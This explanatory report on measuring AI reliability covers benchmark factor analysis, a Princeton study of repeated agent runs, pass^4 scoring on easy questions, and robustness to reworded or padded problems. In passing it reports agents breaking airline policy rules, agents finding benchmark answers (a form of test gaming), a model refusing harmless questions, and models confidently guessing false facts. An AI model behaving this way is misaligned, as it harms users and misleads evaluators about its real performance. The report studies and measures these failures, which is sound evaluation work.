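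Zhu cautions that "almost any competent capability measure would pass these checks." Even a list of models in order of release would correlate strongly with Zhu's estimates. The agreement with the ECI isn't fully independent evidence either, because Epoch AI supplied the benchmark scores for both. A stricter check compared Zhu's estimates with models' answers to individual questions on five benchmarks. The typical rank correlation was 0.73, but it was only 0.10 on chess puzzles.

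Zhu then tested how much the estimates depended on particular benchmarks. Ten benchmarks link older models to newer ones on the scale, and six of them seemed to work differently for models released in different years, possibly because newer models had seen the questions in training. Leaving out those six hardly changed the order of the models (rank correlation 0.998), but it changed the distances between them. In one version of the analysis, the estimated price difference between a more capable and a less capable model fell by about half.

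The result supports Hardt's view that rankings carry over between tests better than scores do, but rankings are less stable at the top. Hardy and colleagues compared the leaderboard's order with an order based on their general factor, after adjusting for who submitted each model and how they had trained it. The correlation between the two orders was 0.86 overall. About 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one of the models in the top 1% did.

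### What a common factor can miss

Kearns suggests that many imperfect maths benchmarks together can give a good estimate of mathematical ability, because their errors tend to cancel out. This works when the errors are independent, but adding more benchmarks doesn't remove a bias they all share.

Suppose that ability explains 50% of the variance on each of 12 benchmarks, and that test preparation, uncorrelated with ability, explains another 30%. Each pair of benchmarks will correlate at 0.8, and the largest component will account for 82% of the variance. The results would be the same if ability explained 80% and preparation had no effect. A researcher who saw only the scores could not tell these cases apart, even though preparation accounts for three-eighths of the general factor in the first case.

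Preparation for known tests is a realistic worry, because Krakauer notes that developers optimise their models for known benchmarks and train them on overlapping collections of text. The way a test is run can also affect the scores. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* covers 16 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out a task. The two largest dimensions in those scores were the model's capability and the effect of the harness, which the analysis could separate only because both the model and the harness varied. Hardy and colleagues found something similar in individual answers, where some pairs of questions had more in common than any of their six structures could explain.

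A common factor can reflect reliability only if the tests record it. Suppose a group of models has pass@1 scores that rise together on every benchmark, from 60% for the weakest model to 80% for the strongest, so that one factor explains all the differences in their scores. If the weakest model always solves the same 60% of tasks, its pass^4 is 60%. If the strongest has an 80% chance on every task, with independent attempts, its pass^4 is 41%. The model with the highest general score would then be less consistent than the weakest, and the average scores would not show this.

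The 12 benchmarks in Zhu's leaderboard study include AA-Omniscience, which penalizes wrong answers. Scores on it correlate positively with scores on the other 11, which is some evidence that a kind of dependability rises with general capability. But a model can also score higher by answering more questions correctly, without becoming more likely to decline a question it would get wrong.

These studies don't show that reliability is separate from capability either. Zhu proposes testing a new benchmark by adjusting for release date, checking whether its score forms its own factor, and then trying to predict that score from existing ones. Researchers could help settle the question by applying this procedure to a measure of consistency, provided the measure doesn't rise automatically with accuracy. If ordinary benchmark scores predicted consistency well, even among models released at about the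 same time, a composite index would be a reasonable guide to consistency. The test would require running many models repeatedly on the same tasks.

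## Agents run repeatedly on the same tasks

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 agents on the same tasks several times, reworded the instructions, made some of the tools fail and asked the agents how confident they were in their answers. They concluded that about two years of large gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. Their data give fairly good evidence that agents have made little progress at telling which of their answers are wrong. The evidence for the broader conclusion is weaker, because accuracy and their reliability score are on scales that are hard to compare, and because an agent that fails every time scores as well on one of their main measures as an agent that succeeds every time.

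### How they tested the agents

One of the two benchmarks, GAIA, has 165 questions for a general assistant that can browse the web, run code and open files. Each question has one short answer, which the agent has to match exactly. The easiest questions take one or two steps and the hardest take six or more. People typically get over 90% right.

The other benchmark is the airline half of τ-bench. The agent talks to a simulated customer, and a program checks whether the agent left the airline's database in the right state. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 tasks. According to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page, the other 24 had faults such as wrong passenger details in the answer key, or a required cancellation that the airline's policy forbids.

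The agents run on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest is Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, and the newest is Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026, so the study doesn't cover more recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5. All the agents used the same harness on a given benchmark. The test procedure had six parts:

- The researchers ran each task five times under identical conditions. Where a model allowed it, they set its temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero.
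- GPT-4o wrote five new versions of each instruction in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and unfinished sentences.
- The test software introduced a fault, such as a timeout or a server error, into 20% of tool calls.
- It also changed formats, for example by turning "14:00:00" into "2:00 PM" or renaming a field in a database.
- After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its own work from 0 to 100.
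- GPT-4o read the records of the runs, looked for broken rules and rated how harmful any errors were.

Some of these conditions are milder than they sound. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a temperature of zero may make agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use. In their published code outline, the test software tries up to three times to recover from a fault before the agent sees an error. The chance that all three attempts fail is about 10% (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so only about 2% of all tool calls end in an error.

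The rewordings also sometimes change the task. One original question is about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A published rewording names both France and Paris, which removes most of what has to be worked out.

### Twelve measures of reliability

Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given time under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can apply this definition to AI agents yet, because agents face an open-ended range of tasks in changing conditions and people don't agree on what counts as a failure. For example, an agent might get the right result by breaking a rule.

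They turned instead to fields such as aviation, nuclear power and car safety, and found four concerns common to all of them. They measured each concern in two to four ways, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher is better.

| Concern | Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed on a task, averaged over tasks |
| | Mix of actions | 1 − the average difference between two runs in how often the agent takes each type of action |
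| | Order of actions | 1 − the average share of steps that differ between the action sequences of two runs |
| | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average variation in cost, time and similar quantities, relative to their mean |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with faults ÷ normal accuracy, up to a maximum of 1 |
| | Environment | Accuracy with changed formats ÷ normal accuracy, up to a maximum of 1 |
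| | Prompts | Accuracy with reworded instructions ÷ normal accuracy, up to a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success |
| | Brier score | 1 − the average of (c − y)², where c is confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure |
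| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rules |
| | Harm | 1 − the average severity of the worst violation, over tasks with a violation |

The outcome measure is the probability that two independent runs of a task give the same result, rescaled so that an agent that succeeds half the time scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. If an agent has probability p of solving the task, two runs agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which rescales to (2p − 1)².

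Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. An agent that gets 70% of its tasks right and reports 70% confidence on every task is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify its failures. An agent that reports 40% confidence on its successes and 30% on its failures is badly calibrated but discriminates perfectly, so its owner could send the low-confidence tasks to a human checker. Random confidence ratings give a discrimination score of about 0.5.

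The Brier score combines the two. An agent that reports 90% confidence loses 0.01 if it succeeds and 0.81 if it fails.

To score safety, the researchers multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of the worst violation in each of those tasks, then subtract this risk from 1. An agent that breaks a rule in 10% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5, has a risk of 0.05 and a safety score of 0.95.

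The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. In the published tables, the predictability score always equals the Brier score, so calibration and discrimination affect the overall score only indirectly. The researchers left safety out of the overall score because they worried that averaging would hide rare but severe failures.

### The correction to the consistency measure

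The preprint used a different, mistaken formula for outcome consistency, 1 − s²/(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of a task's runs that passed and s² is the sample variance of their results. For pass-or-fail results over K runs, s² always equals K/(K − 1) times p(1 − p). With five runs, the formula therefore gave 1 − 1.25 = −0.25 for every task with mixed results, and the software changed this to zero.

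An agent that succeeded in four out of five runs of a task thus got the same score, zero, as one that succeeded in three. The average over all tasks was just the share of tasks on which every run had the same result. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with the study's latest results, credits four readers who noticed the problem independently. The corrected formula divides the observed variance, p(1 − p), by its maximum, 1/4, and subtracts the result from 1, which gives (2p − 1)². An agent now scores 0.36 on a task with four successes in five runs, and 0.04 on one with three.

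In their essay on the preprint, Rabanser and colleagues gave a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency. The range on the tracker is now 55% to 87%. It changed partly because of the correction, but the researchers also added models and repaired the test software, in part to stop agents from finding GAIA's answers. They say the overall trend still holds.

A small upward bias remains. A task that an agent solves half the time should score 0, but its measured score averages 0.20 because five runs can't split evenly.

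### What the agents scored

On the tracker, average accuracy over the two benchmarks ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. The top six agents have reliability scores between 0.84 and 0.87. Their order means little because half of each score comes from 26 tasks.

Agents were more consistent in which actions they took (scores of 0.77 to 0.90) than in the order they took them (0.58 to 0.78). Order matters for auditing and when work is interrupted. For example, an agent that sometimes charges a customer's card before checking the stock, and sometimes afterwards, may cause different problems if it stops halfway. Costs also varied from run to run, especially on GAIA.

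Eleven of the 15 agents kept at least 97% of their normal accuracy when tools failed, but this was not a hard test because few errors reached them. Rewording the tasks lowered accuracy more, with agents keeping between 66% and 100% of it on GAIA. The agent ranked first for reliability kept 77%, as its accuracy fell from 68.5% to about 53%, according to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA.

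Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, most of all in Anthropic's. Part of this improvement comes from higher accuracy. If an agent always reports 90% confidence, increasing its success rate from 17% to 75% would raise its calibration score from 0.27 to 0.85 without any change in how it judges its own work. But accuracy doesn't explain all the differences between agents. On GAIA, one agent with 68.5% accuracy scored 0.97 for calibration, while another with 73.3% accuracy scored 0.76.

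Discrimination has improved much less. On GAIA, the most accurate of the 15 agents (79.2%) had the lowest discrimination score, 0.57, while the least accurate (12.9%) scored 0.73. This may be because the mistakes a strong agent still makes are the hardest to notice. A user who checked the most accurate agent's least confident answers would find only slightly more errors than by checking the same number at random. On τ-bench, discrimination has generally improved in recent models, but from such a low level that most agents still couldn't raise their accuracy by declining the tasks they were least confident about. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had a modest ability to do so.

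The clearest progress was in safety. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of τ-bench tasks, according to Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* page. GPT-5.2, released 21 months later, did so in 5% of tasks, a figure calculated from the compliance score on Princeton's *GPT-5.2* page. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. Arachne's *AI's Reliability Gap*, a magazine essay about the study, reports that newer models still commit medium- or high-severity violations, GPT-5.5 in 6% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 in 12%.

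The researchers found modest overall gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA, perhaps because GAIA's open-ended web searches can go wrong in more ways. They say GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

How much more reliable GPT-5.5 is than its predecessor depends on which version it is compared with. The study includes GPT-5.2 with and without extended reasoning. Without it, GPT-5.2 scored 0.72 for reliability on GAIA, while Princeton University's *Agent* page lists 0.79 for GPT-5.5. Nearly all of that gain came from robustness, which rose from 0.78 to 0.95. Consistency rose from 0.59 to 0.61 and predictability from 0.78 to 0.80, while accuracy rose from 33% to 63%.

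### Does reliability lag behind accuracy?

The highest-ranked agent is more than four times as accurate as the lowest-ranked, but only about a quarter more reliable. However, the lowest-ranked agent scores 0.69 for reliability, which leaves much less room for improvement than in accuracy. A fairer comparison is how much of the shortfall from a perfect score disappears on each measure. The last column of this table was calculated for this report from the study's published, rounded scores.

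| | Lowest-ranked agent | Highest-ranked agent | Reduction in shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 74.6% | 70% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 | 58% |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.82 | 36% |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.94 | 25% |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.84 | 72% |
| Safety (not part of the overall score) | 0.77 | 0.99 | 96% |

Reliability lags behind accuracy by much less on this measure than in the raw numbers, but the size of the gap depends on some fairly arbitrary choices. The most accurate agent has an accuracy of 80.0% and a reliability score of 0.85. Using it instead of the highest-ranked agent widens the gap, with reductions of 76% for accuracy and 52% for reliability. Counting safety as a fourth equal part of the overall score would narrow the gap by raising the reliability figure from 58% to about 65%.

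Predictability accounts for more than three-quarters of the gain in overall reliability in the table, but the Brier score used to measure it rises with accuracy when agents are overconfident. For an agent that always reports 90% confidence, the score equals 0.19 + 0.8 × accuracy. Raising that agent's accuracy from 16.7% to 74.6% would raise its score from 0.32 to 0.79, a slightly larger gain than the one in the table. The researchers wanted measures that wouldn't rise automatically with accuracy, and this one doesn't meet that aim. Their case looks stronger without it, because consistency and robustness improved much less than accuracy did.

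Outcome consistency has the opposite fault, because it can hide real progress. An agent that goes from solving a task 20% of the time to 80% scores 0.36 both times, even though its chance of solving the task five times in a row rises from 0.03% to 33%. On GAIA, the least accurate agent failed most questions every time, so it scored 0.84 for outcome consistency, the same as the three agents ranked highest for reliability.

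This may also help explain why the researchers found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models know more ways to approach a task and so vary more between runs. Another possible reason is that small models fail more of the tasks on every run.

The τ-bench scores are detailed enough to estimate how many tasks each agent solved in every run. Accuracies of 20.5%, 60.3% and 79.5% match 16, 47 and 62 successes in 78 attempts, but no whole number of successes in 130. This suggests that these scores come from three runs of each of the 26 tasks, not the planned five. If so, a task scores 1 when all three results agree and 1/9 when they don't. GPT-5.2's outcome consistency of 0.795 then means that it had mixed results on exactly six tasks, and the number of tasks it always solved follows from its accuracy. The same method gives these estimates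 for two other agents:

| Agent | Accuracy on τ-bench | Outcome consistency | Tasks solved in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.76 | 1 to 3 of 26 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.80 | 12 or 13 of 26 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | about 0.83 | 18 or 19 of 26 |

Outcome consistency hardly changes from one agent to the next, but the number of tasks a customer could count on rises from at most three to at least 18. Outcome consistency measures only whether the next run will go the same way as the last. Someone deciding whether to let an agent handle bookings probably cares more about pass^3. By that standard, agents became far more dependable on these tasks as their accuracy rose.

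A more basic problem with comparing the two trends is that the reliability score doesn't correspond to any rate of failure. An accuracy of 75% means that the agent fails one task in four, but a reliability score of 0.87 is an average of agreement between runs, squared errors in confidence and ratios of accuracies. The study's separate results are more informative than its overall score. They show large gains in safety and in the number of tasks solved every time, limited progress with rewording, and very little improvement in agents' ability to spot their own failures.

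### The researchers' replies to objections

Rabanser and colleagues chose their measures before running any experiments so that their expectations wouldn't influence the choice. They expect some readers to object that consistency isn't always desirable, because a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would score well but be useless. They reply that users can drop or reweight any measure that doesn't suit their purpose.

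A more serious objection is that agents will automatically become reliable once they are accurate enough, since an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent and can truthfully report 100% confidence every time. The researchers accept this but reply that agents are nowhere near that accurate. They also expect benchmark scores to stay well below 100%, because people keep designing harder tests as models improve.

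The point about harder tests is the weaker part of this reply. A company that wants an agent to change flight bookings doesn't need it to do well on next year's hardest benchmark. The agent could become almost perfect at that one job while average scores on new tests stay low.

How far the failure rate still has to fall is a better argument. The least accurate agent in the study had a failure rate of 83% and the most accurate had one of 20%, about a fourfold reduction. Reaching 99.9% accuracy, the minimum the researchers would accept for unsupervised high-stakes work, would mean cutting the failure rate another 200-fold.

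The reliability an agent needs also depends on who checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants became popular despite their mistakes because a programmer usually reviews the code. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, but Rabanser and colleagues wouldn't let it work unsupervised.

### Repeated runs on other benchmarks

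Arachne calls the Princeton study tentative because it covers only two benchmarks, and lists ten others that support the same conclusion. Most of these report only a single success rate, so they show that agents often fail but not whether the failures are consistent. Two do report success over repeated runs, and their results follow very different patterns.

On the banking version of τ-bench, in which agents have to find and apply rules from 698 documents, the best model had a pass@1 of about 37% and a pass^4 of about 21%. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, its pass^4 would have been about 2%, so its failures were concentrated on particular tasks, as GPT-4o's were on the retail tasks.

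On TaxBench, a test of professional tax work, the best model had a pass@1 of about 78% and a pass^5 of about 29%. This is almost exactly 0.78⁵, the lowest possible pass^5 for that pass@1. If the figure is right, the model had about the same chance of failing every task, simple or complex. That would be very unusual, so TaxBench may have calculated pass^5 from the average pass@1 instead of counting the tasks that the model solved all five times. Results for each task would show whether it did.

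## Easy questions asked several times and in several wordings

An agent can fail because its model makes a mistake, a website is down or a tool breaks. Humanity's First Exam rules out the last two causes because its questions are short and need no tools. Kelly and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and two other parts of Google, published it on 24 November 2026. The best models get nearly all of its questions right, and most wrong answers come from misreading pictures. Results on slightly altered text reasoning problems now look more encouraging than they did in a well-known 2024 study, although irrelevant text can still change a model's answer to a particular question.

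### Building the exam

The team began with widely shared social media posts about new models making elementary mistakes. It sorted the mistakes into types, such as miscounting objects or ignoring an unusual instruction, and wrote new questions of each type. One is the question about steaming coffee mugs, to which the answer is four. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word (green, yellow, white, blue, blue).

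For each original question, the team wrote variants that call for the same skill. Four people tried the original with only pen and paper or a plain notepad, and the team dropped the family of questions if fewer than three got it right. It then removed another 115 families because of ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers or similar faults, which left 136 families of four questions each. Of the 544 questions, 316 include a picture and 228 are text only.

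The variants often differ in more than wording. In the neon sign's family, the other questions ask for the colour of the second letter of every word, of every vowel, and of the second consonant of every word on a whiteboard, each with its own picture and answer. A model may therefore fail one of the four because that question is slightly harder, not just because the phrasing is unfamiliar. As a group, though, the variants were about as hard as the originals. For each of the top 12 models, pass^4 scores on the two sets differed by at most 4.5 percentage points.

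### Scoring one family

Each model answers every question six times, and the team estimates pass^4 in the same way as τ-bench. If c of the six answers are right, the question's score is:

pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four of the c correct answers, and C(6, 4) is 15. A question scores 1 if all six answers are right, 1/3 if five are, 1/15 if four are, and 0 otherwise. Family pass^4 is the product of the four questions' scores. It estimates the chance that the model would get all 16 answers right if asked each of the four questions four times.

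Here is an invented family about pictures of parked bicycles:

| Question | Right answers out of 6 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| How many bicycles have a basket? | 6 | 1 |
| How many have a child seat? | 6 | 1 |
| How many have a flat tyre? | 5 | 1/3 |
| How many face left? | 5 | 1/3 |
| Whole family | 22 out of 24 | 1 × 1 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 |

The model's pass@1 on this family is 92%, but its family pass^4 is only 11%.

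Family pass@4 is the chance that at least one of the 16 answers is right, and here it is 100%. A perfect score doesn't show that a model can answer every question in the family, because a model that got the basket question right every time and the other three wrong every time would also score 100%.

### What the models scored

The table gives individual results for eight models, including the top five, which all had a perfect family pass@4 but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. It also gives family pass^4 separately for two types of question.

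| Model | pass@1 | Family pass^4 | Maths and symbol handling | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 75.2% | 51.5% |
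| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 4.1% |

The gap between family pass@4 and family pass^4 ranges from 7.6 percentage points for GPT-6.2 Astra to 80.1 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Part of this gap arises because family pass^4 requires 16 correct answers, so even a small error rate can lower the score substantially. If GPT-6.2 Astra had a 97.8% chance of answering correctly on each attempt, and the attempts were independent, its family pass^4 would be about 70%. Its actual score is much higher because its failures are concentrated on a few questions.

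The published percentages are precise enough to calculate the underlying counts. GPT-6.2 Astra gave 73 wrong answers in 3,264 attempts, and 66 of them came from 11 questions that it failed all six times. Its results were mixed on only three of the 544 questions, so it was almost perfectly consistent.

Weaker models vary more from one attempt to the next. Kelly and colleagues report that, averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 comes from questions a model always failed and half from questions it failed only sometimes.

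The failures are also hard to predict from similar questions. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had only one question that the model ever got wrong, and it answered the other three correctly on every attempt. A user who sees correct answers to three versions of a task learns little about whether the model will get the next version wrong.

Claude Opus 5.5 led the AA Index in October but ranks 12th of the 18 models here. It refused to answer in 1.6% of attempts, although the questions are harmless. Kelly and colleagues count refusals as failures, which is reasonable because the user gets no answer. If its refusals and its few cut-off answers were counted as correct, its family pass^4 would rise from 63.0% to 67.4%, and it would still rank 12th. A model's top rank on a composite index is therefore a poor guide to its consistency on these easy questions.

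### Questions chosen because models failed them

The team kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Each variant also had to cause at least one failure on a panel of seven models. The exam therefore excludes easy questions that every panel model answered correctly, so its scores don't estimate how often models make mistakes in ordinary use.

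Suppose researchers write 1,000 easy questions and keep only the 50 that the panel makes a mistake on. A new model that fails five of those has an error rate of 10% on the exam, but if it would have answered the other 950 correctly, its error rate on the original set is 0.5%. Making this conversion for the real exam requires knowing how many questions the panel answered perfectly and how newer models would do on them.

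Selection also distorts comparisons over time. GPT-5.5, which was on the panel, scored 51.7% on family pass^4, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4%. That difference probably exaggerates the progress, because the exam consists of questions that GPT-5.5 and a few other models were known to fail. It is fairer to compare models that came out after the team had finished collecting questions:

- GPT-6 Astra scored 83.4% and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. Their pass@1 scores differ by only one percentage point. The uncertainty ranges for their family scores overlap slightly.
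- Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%. Pass@1 rose from 85.7% to 93.4%.

In both cases, consistency improved along with accuracy. This is some evidence that newer models are more dependable as well as higher scoring, at least on short questions.

The gap also remains informative because selection doesn't explain why a new model answers three difficult-looking easy questions perfectly and always fails a fourth that looks much the same. Selection explains only why the exam has so many such questions. The exam shows that these failures exist in the best models and that pass@1 largely hides them, though it can't show how common they are.

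It can't show that people are more dependable either. Individual people got 90.8% of the 136 original questions right, which is below the pass@1 of 12 of the 18 models. Even that figure is inflated, because the team had removed the questions that people found hardest. Someone with a 90.8% chance of getting each question right, with independent attempts, would have a family pass^4 of about 21%. People's errors may be less evenly spread, but the team never asked anyone to answer all four versions repeatedly.

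### Errors of perception and errors of reasoning

Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 read one wrong answer for each model and question and label its cause. They estimated that 73% of wrong answers were visual perception errors. The largest groups were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Gemini 4 Carbon labelled the same answers as a check and classed 72% as perception errors.

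The 73% figure depends partly on the exam's contents, because 58% of the questions include a picture. The top nine models had a family pass^4 of 83% to 97% on text-only families and 64% to 89% on families with pictures. The difference was 8 percentage points for GPT-6.2 Astra but 45.5 for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Extra reasoning also helped much less on questions with pictures than on text-only ones. A company that wants a model to read forms or diagrams therefore needs a separate test of that skill.

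Some questions test both skills at once. The neon sign question requires a model to find the third letter of each word and to see its colour, so a wrong answer alone doesn't show which step failed.

Humans and models struggle with different things. On all the original questions, including those later removed because people found them hard, people did best on vision (84%) and worst on maths and symbol handling (76%). The 18 models did worst on vision and best on maths. People had the most trouble with logical deduction, which models almost always got right. This difference is why it looks so absurd when a system that can prove theorems fails to count the keys on a ring. It also means that how easy people find a question is a poor guide to whether models will fail it.

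The models made two main kinds of reasoning error. In 8% of wrong answers, the model answered the familiar version of a question instead of the one asked. For example, it gave the textbook solution to a famous riddle whose key condition had been changed. Models also made mistakes in simple text procedures, such as reordering letters. Claude Fable 5.2 found 132 of these mistakes, 111 of them from the smallest models. In 42 of the 132, the model worked out the correct result but then gave a different final answer.

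Three-quarters of the wrong answers were perceptual, but the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, also made mistakes in reasoning and language. It scored 88.9% in that category, slightly below its vision score. But the category has only 18 families, so two failed families would be enough to produce that score.

### Word problems with altered details

Text problems rule out errors of perception, so they are a cleaner test of reasoning. The best-known study, Apple's *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), took 100 problems from GSM8K and made 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. For 21 of the 25 models tested, the score on the original problems was above the middle of the range of scores on the new versions. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

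Accuracy fell much further, by up to 65%, when Mirzadeh and colleagues added an irrelevant detail to the problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but two of the models subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. The researchers concluded that models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

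Two later studies weaken that conclusion. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models on the changed names and numbers. After accounting for the fact that 50 versions of one problem are not 50 independent problems, they found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers. When the researchers adjusted for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight, which suggests that those four had trouble with arithmetic more than with logic. The other 12 may still have had small drops that 100 original problems were too few to reveal. All 20 are fairly small, older models, and the study didn't test problems with irrelevant details added.

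*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, an essay on the website LessWrong, describes a March 2026 test of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on math problems with irrelevant details added. Apple had not released its own problems of this kind, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new details for 945 problems. At first, accuracy dropped about as much as in Apple's original study. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each added detail was irrelevant, and passed only 117. One rejected detail was that officials later reclassified three of a basketball player's baskets as two-pointers, which could change the total. On the 117 remaining problems, the three models' accuracy fell by 0 to 2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no change.

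The weakness has therefore largely disappeared on this test, mainly because the test improved. GPT-4o, which did badly in 2024, also did well on the filtered problems. Some doubt remains about the filter, because a second model kept 36% of the details where GPT-5.5 kept 12%. Their selections of what was irrelevant therefore often differed, although accuracy held up with either one. The essay is also too generous about the old mistakes. Unusually small kiwis should still be counted as kiwis, but the essay argues that a model may sensibly leave such fruit out because the questioner must have mentioned them for a reason.

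### Contradictory, reworded and padded questions

Adding a detail that contradicts the problem tests something different, because the model has to decide which statement to use. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) includes a problem in which Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much, so Alex weighs 498 pounds and together they weigh 623. The altered version adds that Alex's recorded weight is 497 pounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answer to 622 in all ten attempts, GPT-5.5 in nine and Claude Opus 4.7 in three. All three models detected the contradiction, so they differed in how they resolved it, not in their arithmetic. One problem can't establish how often this happens, but it shows that a user who asks Claude Opus 4.7 the same question twice can get two different answers.

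Tests that change only a problem's names or wording give mixed results. *INDUCTION* (2026) replaced every symbol in 30 logic problems with a nonsense word. GPT-5.2 then solved 22, up from 20, and Gemini 3 solved 10, down from 12. Neither score dropped sharply, and differences this small don't mean much.

*FormInv* (2026) tested nine older models on reworded mathematical statements. On statements of medium difficulty, where accuracy was 86% to 96%, the more accurate models were also much more consistent across wordings. That relationship did not hold on a harder set, where accuracy was 38% to 81% and every model was noticeably inconsistent. An average score may therefore be a fair guide to consistency on work that is fairly easy for a model, but a poor one on work near its limits.

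Average scores can also hide changes that cancel out. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of nonsense words before questions from four text benchmarks. They asked each question 20 times without the extra text and 20 times with it, then subtracted the variation that chance alone would produce. They turned reasoning off or set it to its lowest level, so the results may not apply to models that reason at length.

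GPT-5.4's average accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions in many subjects, fell by only 2.1 percentage points. But it fell by 26.2 points on the tenth of questions with the largest drops, and rose on others. The table shows the drop on the worst-affected tenth for GPT-5.4 and its successor.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.4 accuracy | GPT-5.5 accuracy | GPT-5.4 worst-tenth drop | GPT-5.5 worst-tenth drop |
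|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 81.2% | 80.2% | 26.2 points | 10.0 points |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 63.1% | 63.8% | 21.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 11.5% | 12.9% | 18.8 points | 4.3 points |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 31.0% | 50.0% | 7.4 points | 11.0 points |

On the first three benchmarks, GPT-5.5 was far more stable than GPT-5.4 but hardly more accurate. On SimpleQA, it was much more accurate but somewhat less stable. Accuracy scores alone would not have revealed these changes in stability.

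Zhang and colleagues found that answers to ambiguous questions were no more likely to change than answers to clear ones. Ambiguity therefore doesn't explain these changes, although it did explain many of the effects of irrelevant details in word problems. The affected questions also differed from model to model, with an average correlation between models of zero on MMLU-Pro. But in Humanity's First Exam, different companies' models often failed the same question. Fifteen of the 18 models failed one variant of a spatial reasoning question, giving 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, while the other three questions in its family caused only 11 failures in total. Checking one model's answer against another's should therefore catch a larger share of the errors caused by irrelevant text than of the errors in reading pictures.

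## Knowledge tests that penalise wrong guesses

Users can work around a gap in a model's knowledge if it answers "I don't know" rather than confidently giving a false answer. Most benchmarks give zero for both responses, so their scores don't show which one a user will get. AA-Omniscience, the AA Index's test of factual knowledge, penalises the false answer. Its results show that leading models make far fewer factual errors than they did a year ago. But models from different companies vary enormously in how readily they decline questions they would get wrong, and a higher AA Index score doesn't reliably mean a model declines more of them.

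### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations and blame them partly on benchmark scoring.

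Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns none. A model with probability p of being right earns p points on average by answering, so even an unlikely guess can raise its score and never lowers it.

Suppose two models both know the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions and have a one in ten chance of guessing each of the others correctly. One abstains when it doesn't know the answer and scores 60%. The other guesses and scores about 64%, but it also gives about 360 wrong answers, so a company that picks the model with the higher score gets the worse source of facts.

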